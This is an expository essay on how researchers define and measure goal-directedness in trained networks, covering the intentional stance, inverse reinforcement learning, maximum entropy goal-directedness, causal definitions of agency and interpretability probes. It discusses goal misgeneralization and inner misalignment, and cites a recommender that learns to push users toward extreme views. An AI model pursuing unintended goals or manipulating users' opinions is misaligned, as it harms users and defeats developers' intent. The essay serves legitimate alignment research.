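# Behavioral and mechanistic definitions of agency in trained networks, and why they disagree

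## What it means to say that a trained network has a goal

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about a particular outcome. People readily attribute goals to one another, almost as readily to cats, and less confidently to thermostats. AI safety researchers attribute them to neural networks because several of their main worries concern systems that competently pursue something their developers never intended. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of a language model navigating a grid, begins by noting that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

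Suppose two programs each steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. One program, the planner, holds a map of the maze, generates possible routes, discards those that run into walls and makes the first move of the shortest route left. The other looks up each move in a very long table that someone filled in correctly beforehand. Each entry pairs a maze layout, a mouse position and a cheese position with a move. In every maze tried so far, the two mice take the same steps. It is hard to say whether both programs have the goal of reaching the cheese.

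Whether the two programs behave alike depends on how many mazes the table covers. It may have no entry for tomorrow's maze, in which case they will soon behave differently. A table covering every possible maze on a five-by-five grid, with each square either open or wall, would need about five billion entries, including those for layouts in which walls seal off the cheese. For a fifteen-by-fifteen grid, the number of entries has 72 digits, and no physical memory could hold them. But if such a table did exist, it would differ from the planner only in how it works inside.

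### How training produces a policy

A programmer knew which of the two programs he was writing, but nobody knows this in advance about a trained network. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. When the input is an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and the output is an action, the function is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions.

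Developers write a score, called the base objective, and a training algorithm produces the policy. The score may be a reward (ten points for reaching a coin) or a loss (a measure of how badly a language model predicted the next word). The algorithm runs the network, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction of improvement. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. The result is whatever parameter values the network has when training stops.

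No one inserts a goal at any step. The score, or base objective, shapes the parameters during training, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the finished model's output no longer depends on it. They therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything.

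A network's goal can differ from its training objective because training selects policies only by their results in training, and different policies may do equally well there. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general point. If two objectives favor the same policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation, a training method that guarantees only optimal behavior in training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

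That "may" does not imply any particular frequency. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the policy that training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Attempts to forecast the outcome are recent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each evaluated in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and treats predicting their behavior from the pipeline as an open problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviors a model will exhibit.

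### Goal misgeneralization and inner alignment

Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" fit the agent's behavior, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor the former.

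The word "competent" excludes ordinary breakdowns. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because the behavior in the new setting must amount to doing some other task well. The definition explicitly does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal.

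Inner alignment is the problem of making the objective that a trained model pursues match the base objective. (Matching the base objective to what the developers wanted is a separate problem, outer alignment.) Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, were describing models that themselves run an optimization process. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. People often mention inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization together, but the two have different criteria. The agent that runs past the coin displays goal misgeneralization regardless of how it works internally, but it has a misaligned mesa-objective only if it runs an optimization process of its own.

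### Dennett's intentional stance

Shah and colleagues took their behavioral notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as did most others, directly or indirectly, who define goals without looking inside the system. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One is to trace the physics of its circuits, which he calls the physical stance. Another is to work through its program, assuming that every part functions as designed, which he calls the design stance. A good chess computer is too complicated for its opponents to do either, so they work out the best move given the aim of winning and the information available to the machine, and they expect it to make that move.

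This last strategy is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and working out what a rational agent with them would do. People routinely use it to predict what animals will do. Dennett remarks that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or its training.

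In 1971, Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a computer helps predict its behavior, and he regarded doubts about whether it "really" has beliefs as misplaced. He went further in *True Believers* (1981), holding that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, having beliefs and desires consists entirely in being predictable in this way.

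Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. This standard can look far too permissive. In Dennett's own example, if we suppose that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that the ascription gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. But a being that could predict people from physics alone could likewise say that ascribing beliefs and desires to us gives it no new predictive power. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. If they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

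On this view both maze programs want the cheese, in so far as the word suits anything so simple, and finding a table inside one of them doesn't refute this. Dennett does care what goes on inside a system, but he thinks one should first find that the strategy works on it and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. He considers it beyond doubt that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in human behavior. He treats the existence of a matching pattern in the brain as a further empirical hypothesis with decent but not overwhelming support.

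The support comes mostly from the size of brute-force designs. As the range of behavior grows, they become too large for any possible machine, as the table for the larger maze does, so something compact must be producing the behavior. Ruling out the complete table does not show that the system plans, though. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay that contrasts behavioral with internal accounts, notes that a maze solver might run a depth-first search (follow a path to its end, back up, try the next) or might just follow good rules of thumb. Trained networks could fall anywhere in that range.

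### Evidence is not definition

Someone who defines goals purely by behavior still has good reason to examine a network's internals, because the definition covers behavior in every situation the system could meet, and tests only sample those situations. For example, an engineer who finds that a maze program is a table with entries for five-by-five grids only can tell without a test that it will fail on a six-by-six grid. Similarly, someone who thinks a goal is a kind of internal structure can take good performance in thousands of new mazes as evidence that the structure is there. Using one kind of evidence therefore doesn't commit a researcher to the corresponding definition.

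The definitions themselves conflict only where no further evidence about behavior could help, as with the complete table. Block made the classic argument from such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), though about intelligence rather than goals. He imagined a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, by retrieving replies from a store of prepared conversations. He concluded that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, while only one of them is intelligent. Block allowed that intelligent systems can work differently from humans, and he counted as intelligent imagined Martians whose psychology runs on quite different mechanisms. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behavior instead of its processes. Whether goals are behavioral by definition is still disputed in much the same way.

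Neither a behavioral nor a mechanistic definition by itself settles what a network's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse pursuing cheese is after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and note that different systems may implement the same pursuit in radically different ways. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measuring it shows only how well a system fits the formal model chosen to describe it. Dennett could accept most of that and still insist that how well the model fits is a fact about the world. On either view, an engineer needs to specify which goals are being compared before claiming that a network has one of them.

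### Four criteria

"Agency" often means goal-directedness, but in biology and philosophy it usually implies more, for instance that a system separates itself from its surroundings and acts by its own norms. Reinforcement learning engineers use "agent" more broadly, for anything that selects actions, even at random. The dispute over trained networks is about goal-directedness, which a network could have without being an agent in the biologist's sense.

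Researchers use four criteria to decide whether a trained network has a goal. Under the utility-fit criterion, a system has a goal if its choices are optimal or nearly optimal for some utility function in a stated class. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system supposedly prefers. Under the prediction criterion, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal hypothesis predicts its behavior better than a rival description without goals. Under the counterfactual criterion, a system has a goal if it would change its behavior to still reach that goal if its actions had different effects. Under the search criterion, a system has a goal if it internally generates candidate actions or plans and selects among them using a represented objective.

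In mazes where the planner and the table move the mouse the same way, utility fit cannot distinguish them, and neither can prediction if it is based only on those moves. The search criterion can, because only the planner searches. The counterfactual criterion depends on whether either program would register a change in what its moves do, for example if "left" began to move the mouse right, and the puzzle didn't include that information.

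### Probes and activation patching

Researchers examine a network's activations to apply the search criterion, or to gather internal evidence for any of the other criteria. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. They change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the network on many mazes, records the activations at a chosen layer, labels each record with a property such as the position of the cheese, and fits the classifier on part of the data. If the probe then predicts the cheese position correctly for mazes left out of the fitting, the information was present in that layer. But the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may itself compute much of the answer from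 information scattered across the activations.

A probe's target matters as much as its success. A probe for the position of the cheese would succeed on both maze programs, since the table uses that position to find its entry. Only a probe for something like rejected routes would distinguish them. Rajcic and Søgaard report a more discouraging result. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. But those classifiers used weights rather than activations, so their failure has little bearing on whether a probe can decode a plan while a network is choosing its move.

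Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular place in a network affect its behavior. The experimenter runs the network on a maze with the cheese on the left, then on a maze with the cheese on the right, and stores the activations from both runs. The experimenter then runs the first maze again, but replaces the activations at one chosen place with those from the second run. If the mouse now turns right, that place carries information that steers the choice. If nothing changes, either the information is elsewhere or the network has another copy of it.

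A cruder form of patching is to set an activation by hand. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes setting a single activation halfway through a network to +5.5, after which the agent often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes interventions as the general way to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from the mere appearance of one. Interventions can establish more than a probe can, but overwriting an activation can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behavior there may be a poor guide to how it normally chooses. Successful steering also doesn't show that the network performs a search, since changing the cheese position inside the table program would redirect the mouse just as well.

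## Two criteria based on observed behavior: fitting a utility function and predicting better

A researcher needs only a policy or a record of what a system did to apply the utility-fit or prediction criterion. But behavior that fits one goal also fits others, so both criteria need a way to handle this ambiguity.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and searches for a reward function that the policy maximizes, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that maximizes a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested that a machine could use it to learn a skill from demonstrations and that a scientist could use it to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

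Their setting, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step it lies in the future. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. The discounted total assigns a number to every possible course of events, so a reward function is one way to specify a utility function.

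Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, Left and Right, with rewards l and r. At each step it can stay or cross over, and its policy is to cross when it is in Left and stay when it is in Right. Starting in Right, the mouse collects r at every step, for a value of r/(1 − γ). Starting in Left, it collects l once and then r forever, for a value of l + γr/(1 − γ). The value of Right minus the value of Left is r − l, so the policy is optimal exactly when r ≥ l. Rewards of 0 for Left and 1 for Right meet this condition, as do 3 and 7, −5 and −4, or 0 and 0.

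Ng and Russell proved a general version of the test, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate as follows. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, Pπ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, Pa is the table when it always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. It is a list of linear inequalities, and in general infinitely many reward functions satisfy it.

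Rewards of 0 and 0 fit any policy, since nothing the mouse does changes its reward. For a mouse that always crosses, only equal rewards fit, because crossing from Left requires r ≥ l and crossing from Right requires l ≥ r. But if rewards may depend on the move as well as the room, a researcher can assign 1 to each move this mouse makes and 0 to any other, which makes always crossing the only optimal policy. The same method works for every deterministic policy in every environment, so the utility-fit criterion must specify a class of utility functions. The mouse that always crosses has no goal if the class contains only unequal rewards for rooms, but it has the goal of crossing if the class includes rewards for moves.

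Letting the supposed beliefs vary as well makes the criterion even easier to satisfy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) assume that an observer knows a system's complete policy. They look for combinations of an imagined environment and a success event for which the policy maximizes the chance of succeeding at least once. Every system has at least one such combination, though it may be trivial. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is the unique optimum for some combination exactly when it is deterministic, so a program that prints the same letter forever qualifies. Many combinations usually fit one policy. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength because the observer can choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to apply it.

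Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and proposed a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behavior. The rule picks the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favors rewards of zero in most states. It returns a single answer, but the mouse's behavior doesn't support that answer over the others.

### Identifying a goal by choosing the environments

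Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they also apply the term to the reward function whose values are all equal.

They illustrate a more serious ambiguity with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less, and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Observing the agent in other mazes can distinguish these possibilities. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y, then it must place some value on y, and the distances limit how much.

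Amin and Singh first suppose that an experimenter can build any environment on a fixed set of states, including physically odd ones in which a single step leads from one corner to the opposite corner. She pairs off the states and lets the agent, in each one, either stay or cross to the partner state, so a single environment compares every pair. The preferred state of each pair goes through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. She then offers the agent, in every remaining state, a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. She finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible α, for all the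 states at once.

With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure needs about 21 environments, seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the halving. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the tolerance. Estimates from a single environment can be much worse. Amin and Singh tested a standard one-environment method on 100 random mazes, simulated as ten-by-ten grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even in the best case, the method's estimate for some square was off by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, and aims to generalize to new ones.

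The guarantee of identification holds only if the agent has the same rewards in every environment, those rewards are not all equal, the experimenter sees the whole policy, and the agent behaves optimally wherever she puts it. Trained networks often break the last condition. Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck because its view was upside down, and an experimenter who assumed optimal behavior would have to conclude that it valued the top of the map.

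### Goals and irrationality

An experimenter who doesn't assume optimal behavior must infer two unknowns from one policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call them the reward function and the planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy, while a human's planner would include every bias and oversight. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help. Any reward function still fits the policy when combined with a suitable planner, because one possible planner outputs this policy regardless of the reward function it receives.

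Nobody would take that planner seriously, and scientists usually get rid of contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. The surprising part of the result is that this fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and they consider three contrived explanations of a policy:

- The planner outputs the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
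- The planner takes whichever action pays most at once, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action pays least at once, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can recover the policy from any explanation, however sensible, by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn the policy into any of these contrived explanations. So no contrived explanation can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation.

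A similar argument shows that a sensible explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple. If "it wants cheese and picks good routes to it" explains a mouse's behavior, then "it wants to avoid cheese and picks the worst routes for doing so" explains the same behavior and takes only a few more symbols to write.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express the conversions briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones. Their support for this comes from human psychology. Describing human bias accurately takes many parameters (an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine). People also disagree about what is rational, and a very long search has found no simple way to separate what someone wants from how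 badly they pursue it. These points may matter less for a small network trained on mazes, but the mirror-image argument does not depend on them.

Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions", as they call them. The definition of goal misgeneralization seems to contain one. The agent that ran past the coin may want to get to the end and be good at it, or it may want the coin and be oddly unable to stop for it. Calling the agent competent means choosing the first explanation.

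### Agents and devices

We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, or as a switch that closes below 20 degrees. If we check only whether the first description fits, we don't have to compare it with the second. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explicitly compares an agent hypothesis, which specifies what a system is trying to achieve and derives its actions from that, with a device hypothesis, which specifies the actions directly as responses to inputs.

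They consider the thermostat a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is a device because Newton's laws predict its parabola, whereas a wish to reach the ground would not explain the shape of the path. Go-playing networks count as agents. AlphaGo's policy network plays well even without tree search, and describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore be an agent on this approach.

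Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. According to the agent hypotheses, it wants one of the balloons and takes a best move toward it, apart from some proportion of mistakes. According to the device hypotheses, its next move depends only on what is in the cell ahead and which way it last moved, again with some mistakes. There are 24 combinations of cell and last move, and four possible responses to each, which makes about 280 trillion error-free devices. Each family of hypotheses assigns a probability to the moves the triangle actually made, averaged over all the family's members. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

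P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)].

The averaging penalizes the device family for its flexibility. Some device can fit almost any short path, but the family as a whole spreads its probability over so many paths that each gets little. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent family won by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device family won by more than 200 million to 1. The agent family also won, by roughly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there outweighed the detours as evidence.

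These odds depend heavily on what each family contains. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to a different one. Devices predicted that path about a trillion times better than agents with a single fixed goal did. When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally switch goals, the agent family predicted the path about 700 trillion times better than devices did.

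A device family that is too broad has the opposite problem. If it includes every computable rule, it also includes rules that imitate agents, so the agent family's advantage can never exceed a fixed amount, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for the computing time they need, which weakens the effect. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents this way, since the method already assumes well-defined classes of each. Orseau and colleagues describe the resulting probability as subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

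Both families can also be wrong. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps came out as a device with probability 0.92, which meant only that the device family had predicted its path less badly than the other family. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would have given the path a higher probability than either family did.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than uniform guessing one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To compute it, they need to know what behavior to expect from a system with that utility function, and they don't want to assume that only perfect optimizers have goals.

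Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an expected utility of 1, one that moves at random has 0, and one that always goes the wrong way has −1.

For each expected utility in this range, MacDermott and colleagues select the most random policy that attains it. They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities of the available actions. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For example, a mouse could attain an expected utility of 0.6 by always reaching the cheese when it is on the right and reaching it 60% of the time when it is on the left. The maximum-entropy policy for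 that utility reaches the cheese 80% of the time on either side, since wanting cheese gives no reason to treat the sides differently. The maximum-entropy policy set contains one such policy for every attainable expected utility, so it covers every level of competence that a cheese-seeking mouse could have.

All the policies in the set have the same form. In a given situation, the probability of action a is

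p(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ e^(β·U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of taking a, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. Negative values favor the worst action. In tasks with many steps, a quantity that also takes later choices into account replaces U(a), and the form stays the same.

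To get the score, MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that best predicts what the system does and subtract the performance of uniform guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and the average is over the system's own behavior. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

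For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes the formula's probability of going to the cheese, e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), equal to 0.8. This gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy 0.8, which is its success rate; its expected utility is 0.6.) The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, which is 0.19 nats better than the ln 0.5, or −0.69, from guessing. A larger β lowers the score. One that predicted 90% success would score only 0.15, because it would lose more on the wrong turns than it gained on the right ones. For a perfect mouse the best β is infinite, the predictions are certain and correct, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

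The score measures the evidence for the cheese hypothesis over random movement. Each run of the 80% mouse multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 1.2 on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 24 runs. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so seven runs are enough.

Fitting β also makes the score independent of the units of utility, because doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, as it effectively is in some earlier methods, the perfect mouse would look more goal-directed with utilities of +2 and −2 than with +1 and −1.

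When the utility function is unknown, researchers search a class of candidate functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent the candidates. Such a search can miss the best candidate, so the reported score is only a lower bound. Researchers must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure they consider easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions.

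### Where the score is surprising

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the same as one that always finds it. The best-fitting β for the mouse that runs away is minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG reflects how unlikely it is that a policy's results are accidental, and a policy that always fails is not failing by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. This works only if the utility function is known. Otherwise, a positive β with one utility function predicts the same moves as a negative β with its opposite, the same mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

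The trick of rewarding whatever the policy does also works here. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in computing a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. A researcher has to define utility over other variables, such as positions on a grid, and if the system is pursuing something those variables don't capture, its score will be misleadingly low. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, could cite this choice of variables in support of their view.

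MEG also doesn't always distinguish a system's goal from the means of reaching it. If the square where the mouse ends up determines whether it eats, then its score for reaching squares is at least as high as its score for eating. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the same is true of any intermediate step through which all of a system's influence on the final outcome must pass.

Easier goals generally get lower scores, even when the policy is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent toward a cliff, with goal regions one, two, three and four squares long. The scores for the true reward function were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, respectively. Many policies reach a large goal region often, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. When they searched for a utility function instead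 of using the true one, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted them more closely. With a large goal region, the best-scoring utility function therefore rewarded fewer squares than the one the policy was built to maximize.

An agent that lacks the skill for a task will also score low on MEG, even if it makes full use of the skills it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

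MEG also depends on where a policy leads, because it averages over the situations the system itself brings about. Suppose two mice follow the same rules everywhere except at the entrance to a maze. One turns left, into a series of forks where either mouse would choose correctly all the way to the cheese. The other turns right, into a closed, empty chamber where either mouse would wander at random. The first mouse gets credit at every fork, while the second gets credit for its first turn at most. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behavior under deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit a particular set of situations, but they leave that to future work.

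### The existence of a fit and the advantage over a rival

The corridor mouse that moves at random shows how the two criteria differ. The utility-fit criterion requires only that some utility function fits the behavior, and one always does if the class includes the function that values cheese and no cheese equally. Under the prediction criterion, that function scores zero above chance, because it gives every policy the same expected utility and the most random of those policies is uniform guessing.

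The utility-fit criterion is hard to apply to the 80% mouse. The mouse is exactly optimal only under a utility function that values cheese and no cheese equally, and the researcher has to choose a threshold to decide whether 80% counts as nearly optimal. The prediction criterion needs no such threshold, because the cheese hypothesis predicts the mouse's choices 0.19 nats better than guessing.

But the size of that advantage depends on the alternative hypothesis used for comparison. A mouse with a fixed reflex to turn toward the smell of cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats against chance, yet the cheese hypothesis would predict its moves no better than a device hypothesis that described the reflex.

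## Two criteria that go beyond observed behavior: changed consequences and internal search

A mouse that turns toward the smell of cheese by reflex and a mouse that plans a route can make the same moves as long as moves have their usual effects. The counterfactual criterion concerns what each mouse would do if those effects changed, and the search criterion concerns how each mouse produces its moves.

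### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is the best shape for blocking the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does, may count the rock as an agent. That approach also provides little basis for classifying a system that makes a single choice between two actions, since every description of that choice is very short. The definition in *Discovering Agents* can still apply to such a system, because even a single choice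 can change when its effects do.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. A mouse that chooses right reaches the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.70, and a mouse that chooses left reaches it with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of choosing right is

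(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually moves opposite to its choice, and it should choose left to reach the cheese on the right.

Kenton and colleagues describe the situation with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables represent what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the object-level variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

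An experimenter who pushes the mouse leftward in one trial intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot prepare for it. If she changes the ice for hundreds of trials, she intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse has a chance to adapt. To test for agency, she changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, waits for the mouse's behavior to settle, and checks whether its decision rule has changed. If changing p changes the rule, the mouse is responding to how its choices affect its position.

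A further step separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it, which the maximum entropy score cannot always do. The experimenter makes cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and then varies the ice again. A mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice because its position no longer matters, whereas one that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting. In the original example, the procedure therefore identifies the cheese as the mouse's goal and its position as a means.

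Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all decisions and goals if, among other things, the experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship between the variables and every agent responds optimally to every change. Amin and Singh needed a very similar optimality assumption to identify rewards. Without the optimality assumption, a system that fails to adapt may lack the goal or may just be bad at pursuing it.

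The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, and a model cannot represent that question without a variable for when the mouse eats.

In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, the blog post that announced the paper, Ryan Carey argued that the definition works well once someone has divided a system into object-level and mechanism variables, but that physical systems don't come divided. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that evolution in another kind of world would have given people another reflex, so he attributed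 the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution". Trained networks raise the same issue of whether to attribute an adaptation to the process that produced the system, since they are produced by training.

### Whether retraining counts as adapting

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with its design process is one. They conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally would not adapt.

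They consider this an insight rather than a problem, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. One of their examples shows why the larger system can matter. A content recommender might learn to push users toward extreme views, since people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past click data. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommendations. On this reading, the system adapts to how it influences people, even though its reward doesn't include their later opinions.

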